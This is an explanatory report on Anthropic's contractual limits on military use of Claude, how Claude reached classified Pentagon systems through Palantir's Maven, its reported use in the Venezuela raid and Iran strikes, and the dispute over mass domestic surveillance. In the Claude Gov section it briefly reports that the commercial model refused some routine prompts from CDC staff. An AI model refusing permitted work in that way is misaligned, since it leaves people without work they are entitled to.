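# Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, and Claude's reported use in Venezuela and Iran in 2026

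## How Claude reached classified military systems

Claude is an artificial intelligence model made by Anthropic. Early in 2026, news organisations reported that the US military had used it in the 3 January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February. The Wall Street Journal reported the use in Venezuela, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, and CBS News reported the use in Iran, according to Ticong (2026), *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Anthropic's public rules for customers, the Usage Policy, restrict the use of Claude for violence, weapons and surveillance. Its looser terms for military and intelligence work (the government terms) still rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack with no human decision. Whether either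 operation broke the rules that applied to it depends partly on how a commercial language model came to run on classified military networks, and on whose contracts put it there.

Most of the dates below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

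- Mid-2024: Anthropic offers two Claude models through Amazon's cloud services for government and intelligence customers.
- 7 November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce that Claude is available to defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software.
- March 2025: the Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.
- July 2025: the Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.
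- Autumn 2025: the Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".
- 3 January 2026: US forces capture Maduro.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems.
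- 28 February 2026: the strikes on Iran begin.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues.
- 27 August 2026: the California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September 2026: a federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, in a separate case under a second law, as reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- October 2026: Palantir's chief technology officer says the Pentagon has "already" replaced Claude, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

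### The model, the companies and the networks

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce answers. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, explains that such a model samples each answer from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules. The same question can therefore get different answers, and some are wrong but stated confidently. With access to other software, Claude can also carry out tasks, such as retrieving information or writing and running code, with little further instruction. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. The company released Claude in March 2023.

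Palantir sells software that lets an organisation's staff search and act on its scattered data in one place. Its military AI work goes back to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find and track objects in drone and satellite footage. Google initially worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

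A classified network is one the government keeps separate from the public internet and approves for secret information. Before a supplier can run its product there, the Pentagon has to accredit the cloud environment that will host it. The Pentagon grades these environments by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 goes up to "secret", one step below "top secret".

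### From Amazon's cloud to Claude Gov

Anthropic first moved into government work in mid-2024, when it listed Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in the Amazon Web Services marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's service for government work. It also made the first exceptions to its Usage Policy, which let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept the ban on designing or using weapons.

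The partnership of November 2024 mattered far more for what came later. Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside its AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's own data. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon supplied the cloud and the service for running the model on it, and Palantir supplied the application and an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. Palantir's accreditation, rather than one of Anthropic's own, let Claude work on secret data. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said his company was the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. As evidence of its value, he gave a commercial example of an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built on AIP and Claude, to cut one underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

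Those were ordinary commercial models, but in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers, through partner platforms. Anthropic announced the models that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) and restricted access to people who work in classified environments. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), the company had tuned them to handle classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents, work with more languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data.

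The change most relevant to military use is in what Claude refuses. Anthropic trains commercial Claude to decline certain requests, some of which are routine work in an intelligence agency. Anthropic describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" them and gives military operations and threat analysis as examples. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using the commercial model, which lacked this adjustment and refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

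Meanwhile, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was vetting Anthropic itself. After an 18-month review, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude at Impact Levels 4 and 5 and at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud products. These are the top certifications for unclassified information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that the Pentagon cleared Anthropic while the company's restrictions on military use were already in force, and did not regard them as a security risk at that time.

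In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was to identify where its models could help and build prototypes tuned on Pentagon data. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same maximum value. Anthropic's agreement was its first directly with the office, but Claude had reached classified networks earlier and was already part of Palantir's classified workflows when Anthropic announced the award.

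### Who agreed to what with whom

Anthropic therefore had two contractual links to the Pentagon. One, the July 2025 agreement, was direct. Claude reached military operations through the other, in which Palantir was the prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and brings in other suppliers. The Pentagon bought software from Palantir, and Palantir obtained Claude from Anthropic.

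According to the court, it was the Pentagon's "platform partners" that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for this work. By January 2026 that policy was looser than the commercial one but still banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's two red lines. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", a description that fits Palantir.

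On this account, Anthropic's assurance that the limits would be respected in operations came mainly from a contractor, Palantir. How far the military was also bound would depend on the terms that Palantir's contract with the Pentagon passed on. Anthropic maintains that its direct contracts carried the limits too, and its complaint mentions a government-specific addendum to the Usage Policy. Before the lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the same position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that the two prohibited uses had "never been included in our contracts with the Department of War".

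### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

The best-documented military use of Claude is in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system in May 2024, worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists the new ceiling as $1.275 billion. Maven had more than 20,000 active users when the ceiling was raised. CSIS estimates about 80,000 for 2026, though this only extrapolates from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By March 2026 every combatant command had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

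Maven combines intelligence feeds on one map. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, search drone and satellite imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. Within the program, a user can select a target, see which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, and compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects. Human analysts remain responsible for checking these labels.

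Claude reached Maven through AIP, the layer that connects Maven to a language model. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes three of AIP's tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven CSIS also uses, interviewed Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Batir told her that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold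 increase from computer vision. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that people close to the system saw the language model as part of targeting and not only as an aid to paperwork.

The companies and the Pentagon describe Claude's work differently. In 2024 Palantir listed processing large amounts of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". By February 2026 Amodei's list was more military: intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Pentagon officials have tended to talk about Maven as a whole. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff could now identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out in one system instead of eight or nine. Michael did mention that Claude itself was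 good at coding.

Press accounts link Claude most closely to weapons. Capital Brief, relaying the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was supplying real-time targeting and target prioritisation for the campaign in Iran. Palantir says, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Both accounts can be true if Maven is decision support, meaning software that gathers information, ranks options or makes suggestions and leaves the decision to a human. Maven contains many models, so the reported claim doesn't establish how much of the ranking Claude did. CSIS is even less specific about the Venezuela raid, saying only that the military used Claude through "an unspecified Palantir system".

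### The only model on the network

Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its generation) on the Pentagon's classified systems when the two operations took place. According to Scientific American, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for military users, but in February 2026 their models were running only on unclassified systems. This makes the press reports easier to believe, because if troops used a frontier language model on a classified network in January 2026, it was almost certainly Claude, though this doesn't show what they used it for.

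Anthropic's position as the only supplier also explains why a dispute over contract wording became so bitter. The Pentagon could not use another company's model on the network for jobs that Anthropic prohibited, so Anthropic's terms were in effect the terms for all frontier language-model work on classified systems. On 27 February Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Amodei had written the day before that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

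The Pentagon also could not leave quickly. CSIS quotes Michael as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. Part of the difficulty was that Maven relied on prompts and workflows made with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Scientific American reported, but the move took months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of it was done and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

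## What Anthropic's rules said, and which applied to the military

Press coverage of the two operations often treated Anthropic's rules as a single set. In fact there were three layers, which differ in whom they bind and how much they forbid:

- The Usage Policy is public and applies to every customer that has no separate agreement. It is the strictest layer on violence, weapons and surveillance.
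- The government terms are the restrictions in Anthropic's agreements for military and intelligence work. They relax the Usage Policy, and their full text is not public.
- The two red lines are the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They are part of the government terms, and they are the only restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up when the Pentagon asked it to drop them all.

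A use of Claude can therefore break the Usage Policy but comply with the government terms. Even a use that crosses neither red line can break another restriction in the government terms.

Anthropic added to the confusion by using one name for two sets of rules. In February 2026 the company told Fortune that government agencies used Claude for intelligence work "in line with our Usage Policy" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*). The public policy forbids much ordinary intelligence work, so this statement makes sense only if "Usage Policy" includes the version for governments. Anthropic (2026) used the name the same way in its complaint against the Pentagon, writing that the department had operated "under the terms of the Usage Policy" without raising any problem. Elsewhere in the complaint, the company explains that it does not hold the military to the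 restrictions it places on civilians.

### The public rules in January 2026

The version of the Usage Policy in force during the Venezuela raid took effect on 15 September 2025. Its rules on violence, weapons and surveillance are relevant to military use.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) and the current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, use the same words to forbid customers from using Claude to help with or encourage "any act of violence or intimidation" against people, animals or property. The rule makes no exception for soldiers or police officers who use force lawfully, so on a literal reading it bars help with almost any armed operation. Both versions also forbid interfering with the operation of military bases, which would cover an air strike on one. But the violence rule appears under a heading about inciting violence and hatred, next to bans on terrorism and extremism,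 so Anthropic probably wrote it with criminals and extremists in mind, not armies.

The weapons rule mostly covers making weapons. Anthropic summarised it in March 2026 as a ban on "designing weapons or delivery processes for the deployment of weapons". An analyst who uses Claude to work out which building to bomb is not designing a weapon, so for an ordinary customer the violence and surveillance rules would be the more obvious obstacles.

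The surveillance rule restricts military work the most. Under its 2024 wording, customers could not "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. Anthropic listed facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples of banned uses. It rewrote this part of the policy in September 2025 because a list of exceptions for police back-office work had made it hard to follow. Anthropic told customers in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Battlefield management was therefore still banned for ordinary customers in January 2026.

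Anthropic does not define battlefield management. The term usually means software that shows commanders where forces and targets are and helps them direct their units, which closely describes the Maven Smart System. The public rules list it as an example of tracking people without their consent, so on a narrow reading the ban would not cover functions such as planning fuel deliveries. Even on that reading, a customer bound only by the public rules could hardly have built Claude into a system that finds and ranks targets, so Claude's use in Maven depended on the government terms.

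Neither red line appears by name in the public versions of the policy. Anthropic says the policy "has always prohibited" both uses "by its terms", which is a fair reading because the broader bans cover them. A weapon that kills without a human decision facilitates violence, and mass surveillance tracks people without their consent. But the same bans cover a strike that an officer orders and the surveillance of a single foreign general. Anthropic separated the two red-line uses from the other uses these bans cover in its dealings with the military.

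The surveillance rule had caused friction with the government before the military dispute became public. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, citing Semafor, reports that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy and that it annoyed the Trump administration.

### How the wording changed from 2023 to November 2026

Anthropic's rules have not become steadily stricter or looser. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), as the document was then called, forbade customers to design, market, help distribute "or utilize" weapons. It also barred battlefield management, but that ban applied only to businesses and appeared under a heading about covertly tracking, targeting or surveilling people.

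In June 2024, Anthropic extended the battlefield management ban to all users. It also dropped the word "utilize" from the weapons rule, which now covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. After that, the case against using Claude to help fire a weapon depended mainly on the violence rule.

The November 2026 version is far more specific about weapons. Customers may not develop or operate software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or fit weapons to drones or any other "unmanned or autonomous platforms". The surveillance rule now extends to a person's property, movements and associations, and it covers analysis of data collected earlier as well as live tracking. The rules still prohibit battlefield management.

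Anthropic also added a sentence saying that the policy does not exclude any industry as a whole. An arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll, but not for a missile's targeting software.

Anthropic's policy now explicitly bans targeting software. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, lists new weapons provisions among the changes for November 2026, more than eight months after the strikes on Iran began. The current wording is therefore poor evidence of what the rules required in January or February, when the two operations began, and it does not show what the military's own terms require even now.

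### The clause that lets Anthropic loosen the rules for governments

The Usage Policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the policy's restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic may do this only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and Anthropic's safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The clause is worded identically in the 2024 and November 2026 versions and does not appear in the 2023 version.

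The clause leaves nearly everything to Anthropic's judgement. It does not require the company to consult anyone or publish what it has agreed, and it does not list any prohibitions that must stay in place. Under the public text, Anthropic could have waived the weapons and surveillance rules entirely. The two red lines held because Anthropic insisted on them in its agreements, though its public policy did not require it to.

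Anthropic announced the first exceptions in June 2024, for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons". Anthropic's public page on the exceptions also lists domestic surveillance as still barred.

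The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to the dangers a model poses.

Anthropic's mention of the "use" of weapons is slightly odd, since it had just removed that word from the weapons rule. Still, it shows how the company understood its policy in mid-2024, and that reading would have allowed little support for an armed raid. Under those exceptions, Claude could help an analyst spot that a foreign army was preparing to attack, but helping American troops to attack would have been much harder to justify. If nothing had changed by January 2026, the reported use in Venezuela would look like a probable breach.

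### What the government terms allowed by January 2026

The terms had changed by January 2026. At that point, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", according to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Two of those permissions go beyond the June 2024 exceptions, which allowed agencies to analyse intelligence but did not mention collecting it, and kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic must have loosened its terms at least once in the next 19 months. The company wrote in its complaint that it had worked with the Pentagon on changes to the restrictions, in recognition of the department's "unique missions".

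This is the best public description of the government terms. It rests on a declaration that Anthropic submitted, but the government did not dispute it, which makes it considerably more credible given how bitterly the two sides fought over other points. The court was summarising, though, and gave the three permitted activities as examples, so its list does not settle whether the terms allowed other things, such as choosing targets for a strike.

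The court was firmer about the two red lines, finding that the terms for the Pentagon had contained them "at all times". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual promises.

Both red lines are narrow. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He considered current AI too unreliable for these, but called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He objected to domestic surveillance, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, but supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

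A week later, Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. This means each exception rules out a kind of use in every operation but does not give Anthropic a say over whether a particular raid should go ahead.

The government terms appear to have included more restrictions than the two red lines. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions, the company agreed to remove all but two, which were most of them. The sides never completed the new agreement, so some of the restrictions that Anthropic was willing to drop may still have been in force in January 2026. The ban on designing weapons is a likely example, since the exceptions of June 2024 had left it in place.

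In his memo of 2 March, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He wrote that this use was "clearly permitted" under the terms in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael had an interest in making Anthropic's questions look unreasonable, and he did not say what Claude had been doing. Even so, neither side claimed that this use had broken the terms.

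### The reported ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" uses

Gioino's report in Fortune on 21 February 2026 doesn't fit easily with this account. She wrote that Anthropic had the two red lines in its Pentagon contract and had also banned the use of its technology in "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. "Kinetic" is military jargon for physical force, such as bombs and bullets. She concluded that any direct involvement in active gunfire during the Maduro raid would probably have violated the terms.

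If this is right, the government terms were much stricter than the red lines suggest. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows Claude to help with a strike as long as a person makes the decision, while a ban on all lethal uses might not allow it to help at all. Gioino puts the two words in quotation marks but does not identify their source.

The report could be at least partly right in several ways. It reasonably summarizes the public Usage Policy, which bans facilitating violence. It also fits the exceptions of June 2024, which kept the ban on using weapons. Or the words may be a shortened version of a red line, since some reports at the time described one of Anthropic's limits as a ban on *autonomous* kinetic operations. Omitting "autonomous" makes that narrow limit very broad.

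The report might be accurate for January 2026 if "lethal" and "kinetic" applications meant only those in which Claude itself guided or fired a weapon. Collecting intelligence, analysing it and breaking into computer networks would not count, even if troops then used the results in an attack. The court's findings do not rule out such a term.

A ban on Claude playing any part in operations that kill people is much harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has said. Amodei listed "operational planning" among the jobs Claude was already doing for the military. In his March statement, he wrote that the company's "only concerns" had been the two exceptions. Anthropic told the court that Claude's defence applications included "supporting military operations". These would be strange things to say if Anthropic's contracts kept Claude out of every operation involving lethal force.

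The terms most likely let Claude support operations in which people decided to use force. They may also have barred it from directly controlling weapons, even with a human in charge. Only the text of the agreements could settle that.

### One request under all three layers

An invented example shows how much depends on which layer of rules applies. Suppose an intelligence unit has intercepted several thousand messages sent by a foreign official's bodyguards. It asks Claude to translate the messages and rank them by how much they reveal about where the official will sleep that night. Officers read the top fifty, check them against other intelligence and decide whether to send in troops.

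The public Usage Policy would bar this on at least two grounds. The unit is using Claude to track a man's location and other people's communications without their consent, and the ranking helps troops carry out an armed raid. Neither rule has an exception for a government acting under its own laws, so the unit would need separate terms.

The government terms of January 2026 appear to allow ranking the messages. Anthropic described its government addendum as permitting the analysis of "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information". "Lawfully" here applies to how the unit obtained the messages, so ranking them could be permitted even if the raid violated international law. An unpublished term might still prohibit it.

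The request also crosses neither red line. The bodyguards are foreigners abroad, so this is not mass domestic surveillance. Claude is only supporting the decision, and the officers decide whether to carry out a raid, so no fully autonomous weapon is involved.

Small changes to the request can produce a different answer, as the table shows.

| What the military asks Claude to do | Usage Policy | Government terms in January 2026 | Red line crossed |
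|---|---|---|---|
| Rank foreign intercepts before a raid that officers decide on | Barred | Allowed, if lawfully collected | None |
| Search the messages of millions of Americans for suspects | Barred | Barred | Mass domestic surveillance |
| Rank buildings for an air strike, with an officer approving each target | Barred | Probably allowed, but unconfirmed | None |
| Design guidance software for a missile | Barred | Unknown; barred in June 2024 | None |
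| Choose targets and fire at them with no human decision | Barred | Barred | Fully autonomous weapons |

The air strike is the hardest of these cases, and the closest to what the press reported about Iran. Claude goes beyond intelligence analysis by ranking targets to destroy, but an officer still makes each decision. The ranking would break a broad ban on lethal uses, if the government terms contained one. It would be allowed if the red lines were the only relevant limits, regardless of how many people the strikes killed.

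## The limit on mass domestic surveillance

Mass domestic surveillance is the large-scale collection or analysis of data about people in the United States. The government terms that ban it are not public, so the exact scope of the ban is uncertain. Amodei's public statements and the emails in the court record clarify some borderline cases but not others.

### Who the limit protects, and what counts as "mass"

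Two phrases describe the limit, and they don't quite match. "Domestic" surveillance depends on where people are, so it covers a Brazilian student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris. "Surveillance of Americans", the wording in the court papers, depends on who people are and may cover the American but not the student. Two civil liberties groups that support Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), use the widest reading. In the court brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), "Americans" means everyone in the United States plus "U.S. persons" abroad, a legal category made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents.

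"Mass" is even vaguer. Amodei's examples are all extreme, such as profiling the population from purchased records. A wiretap on one suspect is clearly not mass surveillance, but collecting the phone locations of everyone who attended a protest, or the social media posts of several thousand visa holders, might or might not be.

Anthropic wants to support foreign intelligence, so the limit does not cover it. Amodei says he worries that a government could turn its military and intelligence agencies on its own population, and he thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies.

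In practice, foreign and domestic surveillance overlap. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This included those foreigners' messages to and from Americans, as Masnick and Cushing explain on the technology blog Techdirt. The authority was in force during the Venezuela raid and the first months of the Iran campaign, and lapsed on 12 June 2026. ACLU and CDT say it was used to target nearly 300,000 foreigners and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year.

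Anthropic reportedly did not object to Claude being used on FISA material. According to people briefed on the negotiations, it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. The Pentagon wanted permission to collect and analyse that data. If this is right, the dispute was mostly about commercially available data.

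### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that democracies should not cross. He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, which he thought had legitimate uses in defending democracies. Surveillance is therefore the firmer of the two limits that Anthropic set for the Pentagon, which do not include mass propaganda.

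His case against accepting "all lawful uses" runs through the essay, his emails to the Pentagon and his statement of 26 February:

1. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.
2. AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.
3. Existing law was made before this was possible and does not reliably forbid it.
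4. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore allow mass domestic surveillance.

This gives Anthropic a reason to refuse only if such surveillance is wrong even when it is legal. Amodei thinks it is, and in a CBS News interview of 27 February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called it an abuse of the government's authority "even where it's technically legal". In the essay he proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

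Anthropic also had a technical objection. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better models could remove this narrower objection, but they would strengthen the one about democratic values, because a more reliable Claude would also be better at surveillance.

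### How a phone's location reaches the military

The purchase of commercial data is the best-documented part of the argument. ACLU and CDT describe how a company called X-Mode obtained location data and sold it:

1. X-Mode wrote a package of code and paid developers to put it in their smartphone apps. These included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
2. When one of the apps collected a user's location, the code sent it to X-Mode.
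3. X-Mode sold the data, which covered phones in the United States, to customers that included the US military.

No judge has to approve any of these steps, though the government would often need a warrant to demand comparable records from a phone company.

Buyers can use such data to trace where people have been and identify them. US Special Operations Command bought access to a similar product, Locate X. Its users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it, and then look up where else one of them has been. The records may not contain names, but a few points from someone's location history are usually enough to identify them.

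In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had also been buying American smartphone location data for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Five parts of the Pentagon have bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. One of the five is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vetted Anthropic for its security clearance.

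The legality of all this is less settled than Amodei suggests. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications providers, but does not apply to data brokers. It is harder to say whether buying the data violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency says the ruling is narrow and does not address purchases. The ACLU and CDT think the agencies are reading it too narrowly.

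Amodei's argument can hold despite this uncertainty. If a court eventually rules that the purchases are illegal, "all lawful uses" will exclude them from then on, but until then the government's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful.

### What AI adds

Agencies were tracking phones long before they had Claude, but Amodei argues that AI changes surveillance because the bottleneck used to be analyzing data rather than collecting it. In the essay he imagines the government recording every conversation in public, which he thinks would probably be constitutional. In the past nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe and interpret them all, then build a picture of the attitudes and loyalty of most citizens.

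The same applies to purchased data. The ACLU and CDT expect AI to match unnamed phones to people and to combine location trails with browsing records and social media posts. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months could take moments. Amodei adds that AI tools need very few people to run them. With fewer staff, fewer people could refuse to take part or tell a journalist, which may matter as much as the speed.

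There is less evidence that the government already does this with large language models. ACLU and CDT cite a Customs and Border Protection program that flags drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns, and State Department monitoring of social media for alleged terrorist sympathies. They acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how agencies use AI, and none of their examples involves Claude. But language models routinely combine documents and records in different formats, so there is little reason to doubt that they could do what Amodei describes.

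Errors are a separate danger. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. A system that profiles millions of people could put thousands of innocent people under suspicion even if it were wrong about only a small percentage of them.

### The Pentagon's reply that the law already covers this

OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and pointed out that it is illegal. On this view, Anthropic's limit is redundant because "all lawful uses" already excludes such surveillance.

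The reply works only if the two sides mean the same thing by "mass surveillance". Secretly intercepting every American's phone calls would be illegal on almost any view, but parts of the Pentagon already buy everyone's location history and defend the practice as lawful. The department could therefore sincerely disclaim mass surveillance and still want to use Claude to process commercial data. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) recounts that Amodei made much the same point to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, writing that US law does permit domestic surveillance.

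Past surveillance also gives reason to distrust the word "lawful". Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the government obtain business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, and the National Security Agency (NSA) collected those records for nearly a decade. Such programs are hard to challenge in court because people struggle to prove surveillance they don't know about, and the government can invoke state secrets.

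The problem may be ongoing. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the Trump administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide it. Laperruque is one of the lawyers who signed the ACLU and CDT brief, so this is a critic's account.

These examples show a weakness in Anthropic's approach too. Officials who could stretch "relevant" to cover the whole country's phone records could also read "mass domestic surveillance" narrowly, and Anthropic cannot directly see what the military does with Claude. An explicit ban is harder to get around than a general promise to obey the law, but it still relies on the good faith of the people it restricts.

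### The earlier dispute with law enforcement

The FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were among the law enforcement agencies that had trouble with Anthropic's surveillance rules in 2025, according to a Semafor report that Gizmodo relayed that September. At the time, the federal government had access to Claude for $1. An administration official complained that the policy made a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work.

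The obstacle was the public Usage Policy, which prohibits much more than the limit on mass domestic surveillance does. An agent using Claude to follow a single suspect could have violated it, so difficulty with the policy is not evidence that the FBI or ICE wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance.

Gizmodo contrasted the policy with OpenAI's, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might allow any legally authorised monitoring. Anthropic had set its own standard, while OpenAI had largely deferred to the government's. Anthropic's later disagreement with the Pentagon was over nearly the same issue.

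### Whether Congress should decide instead

Many people who share Amodei's worries about surveillance could still think that a software supplier shouldn't settle the matter, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can members of Congress.

Amodei concedes most of this. He told his interviewer that closing the gap was Congress's job and that it was "not tenable in the long term" for a company and the Pentagon to argue over it. In the essay he supported new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He defends Anthropic's limit as a stopgap, saying that Congress moves slowly and AI developers are the first to see what the technology can do. He also argues that a private company may choose what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes its terms can go elsewhere.

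The interviewer objected that if AI keeps advancing this fast, Congress will never catch up and the company's temporary authority will become permanent. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", since the issues are few. That seems optimistic, because a law written for today's data brokers might not anticipate whatever comes next.

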